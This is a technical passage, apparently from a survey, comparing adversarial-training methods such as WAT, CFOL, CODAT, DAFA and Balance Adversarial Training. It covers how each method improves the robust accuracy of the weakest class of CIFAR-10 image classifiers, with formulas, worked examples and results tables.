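$$\bar A+\bar B+\sum_i \phi_i\,(A_i-\bar A-\tau_1)+\sum_i \psi_i\,(B_i-\bar B-\tau_2)$$

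The multipliers φ_i and ψ_i cannot be negative. A multiplier grows while its class violates the constraint on the validation set and shrinks once the class is within the tolerance. Training uses the two terms of the TRADES loss in place of the two errors.

Collecting the terms for class i gives its clean error a weight of 1/K + φ_i − φ̄, where φ̄ is the average multiplier. If cats have a multiplier of 0.1 and the other nine classes have zero, the weight on cats rises from 0.10 to 0.19, and the weight on every other class falls to 0.09. Boundary error is weighted in the same way, using ψ_i. Raising φ_i and ψ_i together increases the weight on the class's whole loss, while raising only ψ_i has the effect of a larger β for that class, as in the deer experiment.

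Li and Liu tested this reweighting without the larger margins. On a ResNet-18, it raised worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.7% with TRADES to 25.4%, and lowered the average from 48.6% to 46.1%. On a WRN-34-10, the worst class rose from 20.9% to 27.1%, and the average fell from 51.2% to 48.4%. Adding the larger margins raised worst-class accuracy by only another 0.7 and 1.5 points, respectively, so most of the benefit of Fair Robust Learning in these tests came from its loss weights.

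### Worst-class training with the Hedge algorithm

Fairness constraints limit how far a class may fall behind. Li and Liu minimise the loss of the worst class instead:

$$\min_\theta \max_k L_k(\theta)$$

Training only on whichever class is currently worst would neglect all the others. Worst-class Adversarial Training (WAT) uses Hedge, an algorithm from the theory of online learning, which shifts weight gradually towards classes with high losses. After t epochs, the weight of class k is

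$$w_k^{t+1}=\frac{\exp\!\big(\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t}L_k^{i}\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\!\big(\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t}L_j^{i}\big)}$$

where L_k^i is the loss of class k on the validation set after epoch i, and η sets the speed. Suppose three classes start with equal weights and η is 0.5. With invented losses for the first epoch, the update is as follows.

| Class | Loss | η × loss | Exponential | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
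| cat | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.44 |
| dog | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
| car | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.24 |

Each class's weight is its exponential divided by the sum of all three, 5.63. Suppose the extra weight on cats lowers their loss, and the next losses are 1.0 for cats, 1.3 for dogs and 0.7 for cars. Hedge adds these to the earlier losses, and the weights become 0.43, 0.37 and 0.20. Cats still have the largest weight, although dogs now have the highest loss, because Hedge uses the total loss over all rounds. This steadies the weights but makes them slow to respond when a different class becomes the weakest.

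WAT uses the TRADES loss and, on CIFAR-10, holds out 300 training images per class for validation. It also adds an entry to the list of classes for the average loss over all of them. This doesn't change the objective, because the average can never exceed the worst class's loss, but it ensures that part of the total weight is shared equally among the classes.

The next table shows how η affected a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

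| Method | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.6 | 21.7 |
| WAT, η = 0.01 | 47.7 | 22.6 |
| WAT, η = 0.05 | 47.1 | 28.1 |
| WAT, η = 0.1 | 46.0 | 30.1 |
| WAT, η = 0.5 | 44.0 | 31.1 |

Li and Liu used η = 0.1 for their main results. At that value, a gap of 0.5 between two classes' losses would have to last about 50 epochs to give one class twelve times the weight of the other. Increasing η from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the worst class's accuracy by one point and lowered average accuracy by two. On a WRN-34-10, WAT raised the worst class's accuracy from 20.9% to 30.7% and lowered the average from 51.2% to 49.1%.

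### What WAT's theorem guarantees

Li and Liu prove that after T epochs

$$\max_k\min_t L_k^{t}\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k}w_k^{t}L_k^{t}+\frac{\log(K+1)}{T\eta}$$

The left side takes each class's lowest loss across all epochs, and then the highest of those values. The best epoch can differ from class to class. Suppose one checkpoint has a loss of 0.3 on cats and 0.8 on dogs, and another has 0.8 on cats and 0.3 on dogs. The left side is then 0.3, but each checkpoint has a loss of 0.8 on one class. A guarantee for a single model would need the opposite order, the minimum over epochs of the maximum over classes, which is 0.8 in this example. The printed rule for choosing the final model uses the same order as the theorem, so it doesn't identify the checkpoint whose weakest class does best.

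Even in the stated order, the bound is loose. It assumes losses between 0 and 1, but the TRADES loss has no upper limit, and a network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% already has a cross-entropy of 2.3. With ten classes, 100 epochs and η = 0.1, the last term is 0.24, about a quarter of the assumed range. The first term is the network's weighted loss during training, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a low loss if training went badly.

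An intermediate step of the proof is more useful than the theorem. It shows that, for every class, the average loss over all epochs is at most the theorem's right side divided by 1 − η. A single epoch picked at random therefore has an expected loss within this bound on all classes, though the result still doesn't cover the single best checkpoint.

Li and Liu also bound the difference between worst-class loss on the training pictures and on new ones. With K classes, one term in that bound is √K times larger than in the bound for the average loss, because each class has only 1/K of the pictures. For losses between 0 and 1, with 50,000 training pictures, ten classes and 95% confidence, the term is 0.058 for the worst class and 0.018 for the average. Worst-class results are therefore less certain than averages, whatever the training method.

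### Showing hard classes more often

Pethick and colleagues pursue the same objective by changing how often the network sees each class. Their method, class focused online learning (CFOL), keeps a score for every class and repeats four steps:

1. It turns the scores into probabilities q with a softmax, and mixes them with equal shares: p_y = γ/K + (1 − γ)q_y.
2. It draws a class from p and a random training picture of that class.
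3. It attacks the picture and updates the network.
4. If the network got the attacked picture wrong, it adds η/p_y to the score of the class.

The division by p_y compensates for how often each class comes up. Without it, a class would collect a high score merely by appearing often. (The printed update subtracts the loss, which would favour the classes that the network already handles well. The objective requires a plus sign.)

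Sampling a class twice as often has the same expected effect on the parameters as doubling its weight in the loss. Pethick and colleagues also tried weighting instead of sampling, and robust accuracy on the worst class was 31.0%, compared with 32.0% with sampling.

The scores also rise at a similar speed to those in WAT. With CFOL's usual η of 0.000002 and 50,000 draws per epoch, a class's score grows each epoch by an average of 0.1 times its error rate, while WAT adds 0.1 times the validation loss. CFOL needs no validation set for this because it uses the attacked training images.

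The mixing parameter γ limits how much weight a class can receive. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 under a 20-step PGD attack, with the standard deviation over three runs for the worst class.

| Method | Possible share of one class (%) | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 10 | 51.6 | 20.7 ± 2.5 |
| CFOL, γ = 0.9 | 9 to 19 | 51.1 | 27.2 ± 3.3 |
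| CFOL, γ = 0.7 | 7 to 37 | 50.9 | 29.7 ± 1.4 |
| CFOL, γ = 0.5 | 5 to 55 | 50.1 | 30.8 ± 5.2 |

With each class capped at 19% of the pictures, the worst class still gains 6.5 points and the average loses only half a point. This agrees with Li and Liu's experiment on cats, where 0.15 worked better than 0.25. The differences between the three values of γ are smaller than the variation between runs.

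Part of CFOL's gain depends on how the checkpoint is chosen. In the main single-run comparison, Pethick and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest average robust accuracy on held-out images, and worst-class robust accuracy was 23.5% for PGD training and 32.0% for CFOL. When they instead chose the checkpoint with the highest worst-class accuracy, PGD training rose to 28.6% and CFOL to 32.6%, which cut CFOL's lead from 8.5 points to 4. Choosing a different checkpoint from an ordinary PGD run therefore gained about 60% as much as CFOL had, but lowered average robust accuracy by 2.3 points.

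CFOL raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.6% to 20.7% and lowered average accuracy from 46.4% to 44.4% when the checkpoint was chosen by average accuracy.

CFOL's guarantee bounds each class's training error under attack, averaged over checkpoints drawn at random from the training run. With high probability, this average is at most 6C/T for every class, plus terms that shrink with more steps and more checkpoints. T is the number of training steps, and C is an assumed limit on the total number of mistakes the network makes, whatever sequence of classes it sees.

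An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if the network misclassifies fewer than one in six attacked pictures over the whole run. Pethick and colleagues put the average robust error on CIFAR-10 at almost one half, which would make 6C/T about 3. They also doubt the assumption about C, because the η that worked best was smaller than the theory recommends. The evidence for CFOL therefore comes from its test results rather than the theorem.

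### The worst mixture within a limit

WAT and CFOL adjust weights gradually. The alternative is to calculate the most damaging weights for each batch and train on those. Without a limit on the weights, this would always put all the weight on the worst class in the batch. That class may be the worst only by chance, because a batch of 128 pictures has only about 13 from each of the ten classes.

Pethick and colleagues tested an existing method of this kind, which caps the weight of every class. With a cap of 12.5%, accuracy on the worst class was 24.4%, about the same as with PGD training. With a cap of 50%, that accuracy fell to 12.5%. These are single runs, but they suggest that the form of the limit matters.

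*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between equal weights and the chosen ones:

$$\max_{w}\sum_{k}w_k\,\ell_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1K\sum_k\log\frac{1}{K w_k}\le\tau$$

Here ℓ_k is the average margin loss for class k, which is the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct one. For each batch, the program attacks the images, computes ℓ_k for every class, and finds the weights with a standard convex solver. It then multiplies the cross-entropy losses by those weights and updates the network. With ten classes and τ = 0.5, one class can get at most about 57% of the weight. No class can have zero weight, because the divergence would then be infinite.

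The margin loss always lies between −1 and 1, but the cross-entropy of one badly misclassified image can be large enough to dominate its class's average. In *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, setting the weights by margin loss gave better results on the worst class than setting them by cross-entropy. Small batches are a bigger problem when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, a random batch of 128 images contains none from about 28 of the 100 classes, and the program gives each missing class a margin loss of −1, the lowest possible value.

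Two epochs of this training raised the worst-class accuracy of a PGD-trained WRN-34-10 under AutoAttack from 24.4% to 35.7%, while average accuracy fell from 52.5% to 50.8%. Four, six and eight epochs gave similar results. Two epochs of WAT on the same network raised worst-class accuracy only to 25.2%. Hedge can change the class weights only slightly in such a short run. At η = 0.1, a loss gap of 1 between two classes makes their weights differ by only about 11% after one epoch.

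Training a PreAct-ResNet-18 from scratch produced a larger gain, from 12.9% to 33.7%, and the average rose from 47.4% to 49.1%. But that run also used weight averaging from epoch 100, which plain PGD training apparently did not, so the improvement can't be attributed to the class weights alone.

The method comes with a theorem that the weighted loss is, with high probability, an upper bound on the average loss over classes in the test data. The theorem does not bound the loss on the worst class. On the training data the result is trivial, because equal weights are among the options and the weighting with the highest loss can't have a lower loss than equal weights. The paper gives the probability as at least 1 − exp(−τn + O(n)), where n is the number of examples. The O(n) correction can be as large as τn, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the correction grows more slowly than n.

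Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, use a different distance, the χ² divergence, which allows an explicit solution. If L̄ is the average of the class losses and s their standard deviation, the weights in Class Optimal Distribution Adversarial Training (CODAT) are

$$w_k=\frac1K\left(1+\sqrt{\eta}\,\frac{L_k-\bar L}{s}\right)$$

where η is now the limit on the divergence. Inserting these weights into the loss turns the whole problem into minimising L̄ + √η·s. CODAT is therefore ordinary adversarial training with a penalty on the spread between classes. It needs no solver, no validation set and no memory of earlier epochs.

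For the invented losses of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6, η = 0.3 gives weights of 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. With η = 0.8, the car class, whose loss is 0.6, gets a weight of −0.03. The derivation drops the condition that weights can't be negative, so any class whose loss is more than 1/√η standard deviations below the average gets a negative weight. Training then pushes that class's loss up.

Zhi and colleagues used η = 0.3 for a ResNet-18 and 0.8 for a WRN-34-10. If we use the errors under attack from the first section's table in place of losses, η = 0.3 gives cats a weight of 0.20 and cars 0.03, while η = 0.8 gives cats 0.26 and cars −0.02. So negative weights could arise in practice with the larger network, where the gap between classes might narrow partly because the model gets worse on the easiest one.

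The explicit solution gives optimal weights only for the chosen limit, and only when none of them is negative. With ten classes, the worst class's loss can be up to three standard deviations above the average, but η = 0.3 adds only 0.55 standard deviations to the objective, so the objective doesn't bound that loss. Bounding it in every case would take η = 9. But when Zhi and colleagues raised η from 0.1 to 2, worst-class robust accuracy rose and then fell, and the average declined throughout.

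With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CODAT reached a worst-class robust accuracy of 32.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 18.8% for PGD training. Average robust accuracy fell only from 47.0% to 46.6%, while average clean accuracy fell from 83.8% to 80.6%.

### Can stronger training replace larger margins?

*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* argues that the larger margins in Fair Robust Learning are unnecessary. According to the paper, they help by making the training attack stronger, which can be done without allowing larger changes to the images.

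The substitute is adversarial weight perturbation, where "weight" means a network parameter, not a class's loss weight. After attacking the images, the program also shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss. It computes the gradient at the shifted parameters, undoes the shift, and applies the update to the original parameters. This trains the network to keep its predictions when both its inputs and its parameters change slightly.

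The table shows the effect of adding this to two epochs of class-weighted PGD training on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives average and then worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Starting network | Before (%) | Class weights (%) | Class weights and parameter perturbation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, PGD training | 52.5 / 24.4 | 50.8 / 35.7 | 52.5 / 36.9 |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 52.5 / 23.2 | 50.9 / 35.3 | 52.5 / 35.4 |
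| WRN-34-10, TRADES with parameter perturbation | 56.2 / 25.8 | 49.9 / 30.6 | 53.9 / 37.0 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18, PGD training | 47.4 / 12.9 | 45.5 / 31.1 | 46.7 / 30.1 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.1 / 20.7 | 45.1 / 28.8 | 47.6 / 30.7 |

Parameter perturbation raises the average in every row, by one to four points. Its effect on the worst class ranges from a loss of one point to a gain of more than six, with the largest gain for the network that had already trained with it. However, when the two epochs used the TRADES loss on the PGD-trained WRN-34-10, adding parameter perturbation lowered the worst class from 36.5% to 32.6% and the average from 50.3% to 48.9%.

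For comparison, 80 epochs of Fair Robust Learning, including larger margins, brought the PGD-trained WRN-34-10 to 33.1% on the worst class and 47.0% on average. So a network can reach a better result without larger margins. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing larger margins with the new class weights, because the two methods also differ in their loss weights, training loss and training length, and no run combined the new class weights with larger margins.

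A larger margin for one class moves the boundary away from that class, whereas parameter perturbation applies to the whole network and favours no class. In the table, TRADES with parameter perturbation but without class weights still leaves the worst class at 25.8%, so most of the improvement for the worst class comes from the class weights. Larger margins can also add to the effect of loss weights, as they did in DAFA under TRADES, though not under PGD training.

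## Which classes should give up robustness to help the weakest?

Giving cats a larger share of the total loss weight in training leaves less for other classes. The methods in the previous section set the weights by how well each class is doing, so on CIFAR-10 they take the most weight from classes such as cars, ships and trucks. These classes are robust enough to give some robustness up, but cats may gain little from it, because a network under attack mostly misclassifies cats as other animals and rarely as trucks. Zhi and colleagues likewise found that adversarially trained models most often confuse classes with similar meanings.

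Lee and colleagues trace the practice of holding back easy classes to work on datasets in which some classes are rare. A network trained on such data is biased towards the common classes, so holding those back makes sense. In adversarial training on balanced data, the bias is towards similar classes, which are often not the easiest ones.

The most extreme way to hold back the easy classes is to remove them. In *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) deleted cars, frogs, ships and trucks from CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on the remaining six classes with PGD adversarial training. The worst class's robust accuracy under a PGD attack was 19.5%, compared with 18.8% when the network trained on all ten. This 0.7-point difference is well within the usual variation between runs. So the easy classes seem to lower the weakest class's robustness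 very little, and reducing their loss weights can't be expected to raise it much.

### Three classes on a line

Lee and colleagues illustrate the alternative with their three bell curves in a row. The middle class, A, is the hardest, with B close to it on one side and C further away on the other. Moving either boundary away from A's centre improves A's accuracy, but the boundary with C has to move much further for the same gain.

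An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. All three curves have a standard deviation of 1, with A centred at 0, B at 2 and C at −4. If the classes are equally common and there is no attack, the best boundaries are halfway between neighbouring centres, at 1 and −2. The table shows two ways of lowering A's error by two percentage points.

| Change | Error, A (%) | Error, B (%) | Error, C (%) | Average (%) |
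|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 15.9 | 2.3 | 12.1 |
| Boundary with B moves from 1 to 1.09 | 16.1 | 18.0 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| Boundary with C moves from −2 to −2.78 | 16.1 | 15.9 | 11.1 | 14.4 |

Near the boundary with B, the curves of A and B are equally high, so a small shift gains A almost as many examples as B loses. Few of A's examples lie near the boundary with C, so that boundary has to move a long way into the bulk of C's examples to gain A two points. Moving it could never gain A more than 2.3 points, because only 2.3% of A's examples are on the far side.

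However, B now has the highest error, at 18.0%, so the worst-class error has hardly changed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the worst class may change in this way. If only the nearer boundary moves, the best possible result is an error of 17.0% for both A and B. The example therefore supports taking robustness from a close neighbour when the aim is to protect the average, but only while the neighbour is more robust than the weakest class. Dogs in CIFAR-10 met this condition in the PGD-trained network of Xu and colleagues, where their robust accuracy was about twice that of cats.

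### DAFA's rule

DAFA, short for Distance-Aware Fair Adversarial training, measures closeness by the network's own confusions. Let p_i(j) be the average probability that the network gives to class j when it sees attacked pictures of class i. Then p_i(i) shows how easy class i is, and p_i(j) shows how close class j is to it. The method has four steps:

1. Train with ordinary TRADES for a warm-up period, normally 70 of 110 epochs, and record the probabilities for the attacked training pictures.
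2. Average them by class to get every p_i(j).
3. Start each class with a weight of 1. For every pair of classes, move some weight from the easier to the harder one.
4. Train for the remaining epochs with these weights fixed.

If i is the harder class of a pair and j the easier, the amount moved is λ·p_i(j)·p_j(j), where λ sets the overall scale. The complete formula for a class is

$$W_i=1+\lambda\sum_{j\ne i}\Big(\mathbf 1[p_i(i)<p_j(j)]\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j)-\mathbf 1[p_i(i)>p_j(j)]\,p_j(i)\,p_i(i)\Big)$$

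where **1**[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first product collects what class i receives from easier classes, and the second what it gives to harder ones.

Suppose the network gives attacked cat images a probability of 0.25 for dog, and attacked dog images 0.50 for the correct label. With λ = 1, a weight of 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 moves from dogs to cats. If the network gives attacked cat images only 0.03 for truck, and attacked truck images 0.75 for the correct label, about 0.02 moves from trucks to cats. The next table adds horses, again with invented probabilities, and lists all six transfers among the four classes.

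| Harder class | Easier class | Probability of the confusion | Easier class correct | Weight moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| cat | horse | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.052 |
| cat | truck | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.023 |
| dog | horse | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.078 |
| dog | truck | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.015 |
| horse | truck | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.030 |

If we ignore the other six classes, cats end with a weight of 1.20, dogs with 0.97, horses with 0.90 and trucks with 0.93. Dogs lose the most weight to cats but regain much of it from horses, so horses end up with the lowest weight, although trucks are easier. Every transfer adds to one class what it subtracts from another, so the average weight stays at 1.

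The factor p_j(j) takes more weight from the easier of two equally close neighbours. Lee and colleagues added it because it gave better results. It also limits how much weight a hard class can receive, since the products for one class can't add up to more than 1. If the network mistook every other class for an easy class, that class could lose much more than its starting weight, so the program sets a positive minimum weight.

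The weight W_y of a picture's class enters the TRADES loss in two places:

$$W_y\,L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le W_y\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

Each class's weight multiplies both the loss on the clean picture and the training margin. With the weights above, cats would train with a margin of 9.6/255 and horses with 7.2/255. The weight does not multiply the penalty for unstable predictions, because Lee and colleagues confirmed what Wei and colleagues had found: a large β for the worst class lowers clean accuracy without making the class more robust.

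Because DAFA leaves the penalty unchanged, it regularises easy classes more strongly than hard ones, as the rule of Wei and colleagues does. Multiplying only the clean loss by 1.2 is the same as multiplying the whole loss by 1.2 and dividing β by 1.2. Relative to its clean loss, the cat class therefore has a β of 5.0 instead of 6, and the horse class has a β of 6.7.

### What the loss weights and margins contribute

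Lee and colleagues tested the loss weights with and without the margins on CIFAR-10. The table shows average robust accuracy first and worst-class robust accuracy second, both measured as in their test of the margins alone.

| Network and training | No class settings (%) | Loss weights only (%) | Loss weights and margins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.8 / 21.3 | 49.4 / 28.1 | 49.1 / 30.5 |
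| WRN-28, TRADES | 54.0 / 26.2 | 53.3 / 30.3 | 53.0 / 34.2 |
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 48.7 / 18.3 | 48.5 / 25.5 | 48.0 / 21.8 |

With TRADES on the ResNet-18, the full method improves the worst class by 9.2 points and lowers the average by less than one point. The loss weights alone produce about three quarters of that gain. On the larger network, the margins contribute almost as much as the loss weights. With PGD training, the loss weights work as well as they do with TRADES, but adding the margins removes half of the gain from the weights.

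The gain also depends on β. At β = 1, DAFA raised worst-class robust accuracy from 16.0% to 20.6%, half the gain at the usual β = 6. At β = 9, DAFA raised it from 20.9% to 29.8%. The average fell by no more than one percentage point in each case.

The scale λ matters more than any other setting. At λ = 0 the method is plain TRADES.

| λ | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class clean accuracy (%) |
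|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.8 | 21.3 | 65.7 |
| 0.5 | 49.5 | 26.1 | 69.1 |
| 1.0 | 49.1 | 30.5 | 67.9 |
| 1.5 | 48.4 | 32.0 | 64.5 |
| 2.0 | 47.4 | 29.3 | 62.2 |

Worst-class robust accuracy rises up to λ = 1.5 and then falls by 2.7 points, while the average falls throughout. The three-class example suggests that worst-class accuracy starts to fall when a hard class has gained so much robustness from its neighbours that one of them becomes the weakest. Clean accuracy on the worst class peaks at λ = 0.5, and by λ = 1.5 it is lower than with plain TRADES. This drop could have the same cause, or it could come from the margins, which grow with λ for the hardest classes.

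It makes little difference when the weights are computed. Worst-class robust accuracy stayed between 29.3% and 30.6% with warm-ups of 10 to 90 epochs, so the confusions after ten epochs are informative enough, and 20 epochs of training with the new weights, including both cuts in the learning rate, are enough for the full gain. Computing the weights early may reduce the mismatch between training and test pictures described in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, because robust overfitting has normally not begun by epoch 70.

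### Does closeness explain the gain?

DAFA works about as well with other measures of how close two classes are. Lee and colleagues replaced the probabilities with the cosine similarity between each class's average output in the network's second-to-last layer, and used a smaller λ of 0.1 because these similarities vary little. Worst-class robust accuracy was 29.6% and average robust accuracy was 48.9%. In another variant, the amount of weight moved between two classes depended on how often the network confuses the easier class with the harder one, instead of the reverse. Worst-class robust accuracy was then 30.2%, and the average was again 49.1%. Neither variant's results differ clearly from those of the original method.

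All three versions take more weight from close classes than from distant ones, so they can't show how much closeness itself contributes. Measuring that would require a run in which cats get the same weight as under DAFA, but the other classes give it up equally or in proportion to their accuracy. Li and Liu's experiment with fixed weights is nearly such a test, and it barely lowered average performance, which shows that a measure of similarity isn't always necessary. There is good evidence that neighbours make a class hard, but only indirect evidence that DAFA's gains depend on taking weight from those neighbours.

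DAFA's gain over plain TRADES also shrinks when the TRADES checkpoint is chosen better. Zhao and colleagues reran both methods on a ResNet-18 and saved the checkpoint with the highest combined average and worst-class robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, DAFA reached 29.0% on the worst class, close to its original result, but TRADES reached 25.9%. This cut DAFA's lead from 9.2 points to 3.1, and the two methods had almost the same average. On a MobileNet-v2, the worst-class lead was larger, at 28.0% against 22.1%, but DAFA's average was 0.8 points lower.

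### Balance Adversarial Training

Sun and colleagues' Balance Adversarial Training also starts from which classes the network confuses. It separates how hard a class is to attack from which class the attacks push its examples towards, and it does not move weight between classes.

To measure how easily each class can be attacked, they attacked a PGD-trained ResNet-18 in small steps of 0.4/255 and counted how many it took to produce a wrong label. As expected, classes that needed fewer steps had lower robust accuracy. They then counted how often the network assigned each class to attacked pictures. The classes it chose most often also tended to have low robust accuracy. Attacks thus easily push pictures out of the hard classes and often push other pictures into them, which fits a group of animals that the network confuses with one another.

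The method has a remedy for each imbalance. During training, it attacks every picture in up to ten steps and stops once the network gives a wrong label. It keeps the last version that the network classified correctly, x⁻, and the first that it got wrong, x⁺. The loss is

$$L(\theta,x^-,y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x^+)\big)+\alpha\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,f_\theta(x^-)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,f_\theta(x^+)\big)\Big]$$

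where U gives every class the same probability. The first two terms are those of TRADES, applied to pictures just on either side of the boundary. They give easily attacked classes smaller perturbations, which Sun and colleagues expect the network to fit more easily. The terms with U push the predictions for these pictures towards equal probabilities, so that no class attracts too many of them.

Equal probabilities on each picture do not guarantee an even spread of wrong labels, though. If the network gave every attacked cat an 11% probability of being a dog and just under 10% for each other class, the penalty would be nearly zero, but the network would label all those cats as dogs.

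Sun and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a 20-step PGD attack. Each cell shows the average accuracy and then the worst-class accuracy, both converted from error rates.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.6 / 68.6 | 47.1 / 18.8 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 87.2 / 72.2 | 48.3 / 20.3 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.2 / 63.7 | 52.6 / 26.2 |
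| Fair Robust Learning, tolerance 7 points | 84.9 / 72.5 | 48.7 / 23.8 |
| Balance Adversarial Training | 87.1 / 74.1 | 55.5 / 29.7 |

On these figures, no class needs to give up anything on average, since the method improves all four numbers by about three to ten points over TRADES at β = 6. Without the terms that favour equal probabilities, worst-class robust accuracy was 26.1%, about the same as with TRADES, while worst-class clean accuracy was still 71.2%. Sun and colleagues conclude that stopping the attack early mainly helps clean accuracy and the added terms mainly help robustness.

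In the ablation, adding the equal-probability term for x⁻ alone lowered average clean accuracy from 85.0% to 83.3%, and adding it for x⁺ alone lowered it to 82.5%. It is hard to explain why adding both raised it to 87.1%.

### Why the gain disappeared in later tests

Two other groups reran Balance Adversarial Training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The table compares their results with the original and with TRADES, again giving the average and then the worst class.

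| Method and test | Attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance Adversarial Training, Sun and colleagues | PGD | 87.1 / 74.1 | 55.5 / 29.7 |
| Balance Adversarial Training, Zhao and colleagues | PGD | 86.7 / 72.3 | 49.6 / 22.7 |
| Balance Adversarial Training, Zhao and colleagues | AutoAttack | 86.7 / 72.3 | 48.2 / 20.7 |
| Balance Adversarial Training, Lee and colleagues | A³ | 87.2 / 74.0 | 45.9 / 17.8 |
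| TRADES, β = 1, Lee and colleagues | A³ | 87.8 / 74.7 | 43.7 / 16.0 |
| TRADES, β = 6, Lee and colleagues | A³ | 82.0 / 65.7 | 49.8 / 21.3 |

Lee and colleagues used the original code and matched the original clean accuracy to within 0.1 points, but worst-class robust accuracy was only 17.8%, lower than with ordinary TRADES. In a second test, which used the same training schedule for every method, the figure was 17.6%.

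The early stop causes the high clean accuracy and low robustness. If the network already misclassifies a picture, the attack takes no steps, and both x⁻ and x⁺ are the unchanged picture. The stability penalty is then zero because it compares a prediction with itself, so the picture does not train the network to be stable. This happens most often in hard classes such as cat.

On other pictures from hard classes, the attack often stops too soon, as it does in Friendly Adversarial Training. Sun and colleagues compare their first two loss terms to that method. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Balance Adversarial Training behaves almost exactly like TRADES with β = 1. It has higher clean accuracy than TRADES at β = 6 but is less robust, both on average and in the weakest class.

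A weaker test attack explains only part of the difference from the original 29.7%, because Zhao and colleagues also used PGD and found 22.7%. PGD also doesn't seem to overstate this method's robustness more than it does for other methods. In their tests, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the method's worst-class accuracy by 2.0 points, compared with 4.5 for TRADES. Their AutoAttack figure may be slightly too high, since a single weaker attack brought the worst class down to 19.5%. The rest of the difference may come from the choice of checkpoint or from training settings.

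The training schedule is probably not the cause. When Lee and colleagues trained DAFA on the schedule they had used for Balance Adversarial Training, its robust accuracy was 29.6% on the worst class and 48.6% on average, compared with 20.9% and 49.5% for TRADES.

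## How does weight averaging affect the weakest classes?

The robust accuracy of the weakest class can change sharply from one epoch to the next. Wei and colleagues tracked PGD training of a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that, between epochs 101 and 120, average robust accuracy changed by less than a percentage point per epoch, while worst-class robust accuracy often changed by nearly ten. Weight averaging, which combines the parameters from many epochs into one network, can even out these swings.

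The average peaked at 53.2% in epoch 108, when the worst class was at 23.5%. Two epochs later, the average was 52.6% and the worst class was at 28.1%. The class that had been weakest therefore gained at least 4.6 points, and the other nine together lost at least 10.6, or a little over one point each on average.

Sampling error can't explain ten-point swings in a class's accuracy. The test set has 1,000 images per class, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the images are the same in every epoch. More likely, the boundaries between similar classes keep shifting. When a boundary shifts, one class gains almost as many correct predictions as its neighbour loses, so average accuracy barely changes.

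### Choosing a checkpoint

Saving the checkpoint with the highest average would pick epoch 108, which is 0.6 points better than epoch 110 on the average but 4.6 points worse on the worst class. Wei and colleagues choose by the sum of the two figures, which is 80.7 at epoch 110 and 76.7 at epoch 108. Pethick and colleagues also gained five points on the worst class of a PGD-trained network just by choosing a different checkpoint.

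Picking the best of many checkpoints also favours lucky results. If the worst-class accuracies of 20 checkpoints vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will be about 3.7 points above their mean. A method whose accuracy swings widely gains more from this choice than a steady one, so comparisons at the best checkpoint tend to understate the benefit of weight averaging. Wei and colleagues don't say which pictures they used to choose the checkpoint. If they used the test pictures, part of its lead would disappear on new ones.

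Lee and colleagues avoid choosing a single checkpoint by averaging the accuracies of several late ones, because they noticed that class accuracies vary more than the overall average. Their figures therefore describe a typical late checkpoint rather than the best one, which someone with good validation data might be able to pick.

### What averaging over epochs does

Wei and colleagues update the exponential moving average (EMA), θ̄ ← τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ, once per epoch from epoch 50, with τ = 0.85. The newest checkpoint makes up 15% of the average, and one j epochs older makes up 0.15 × 0.85ʲ. The latest ten epochs account for 80% and the latest twenty for 96%. The EMA is about as steady as an equal average of 12 checkpoints. Many programs instead update the average after every batch. With 390 batches per epoch, they would need a τ of about 0.9996 to reduce the influence of older checkpoints at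 the same rate.

Averaging the parameters of checkpoints doesn't average their accuracies, as the one-feature example from earlier sections shows. The table lists two boundaries from the experiment with loss weights, treated as two checkpoints of one training run, and the boundary halfway between them.

| Network | Boundary | Error under attack of 0.5, hard (%) | Error under attack of 0.5, easy (%) | Average (%) |
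|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 0.27 | 27.0 | 3.8 | 15.4 |
| Second checkpoint | −0.50 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Average of the two | −0.12 | 21.0 | 8.3 | 14.6 |

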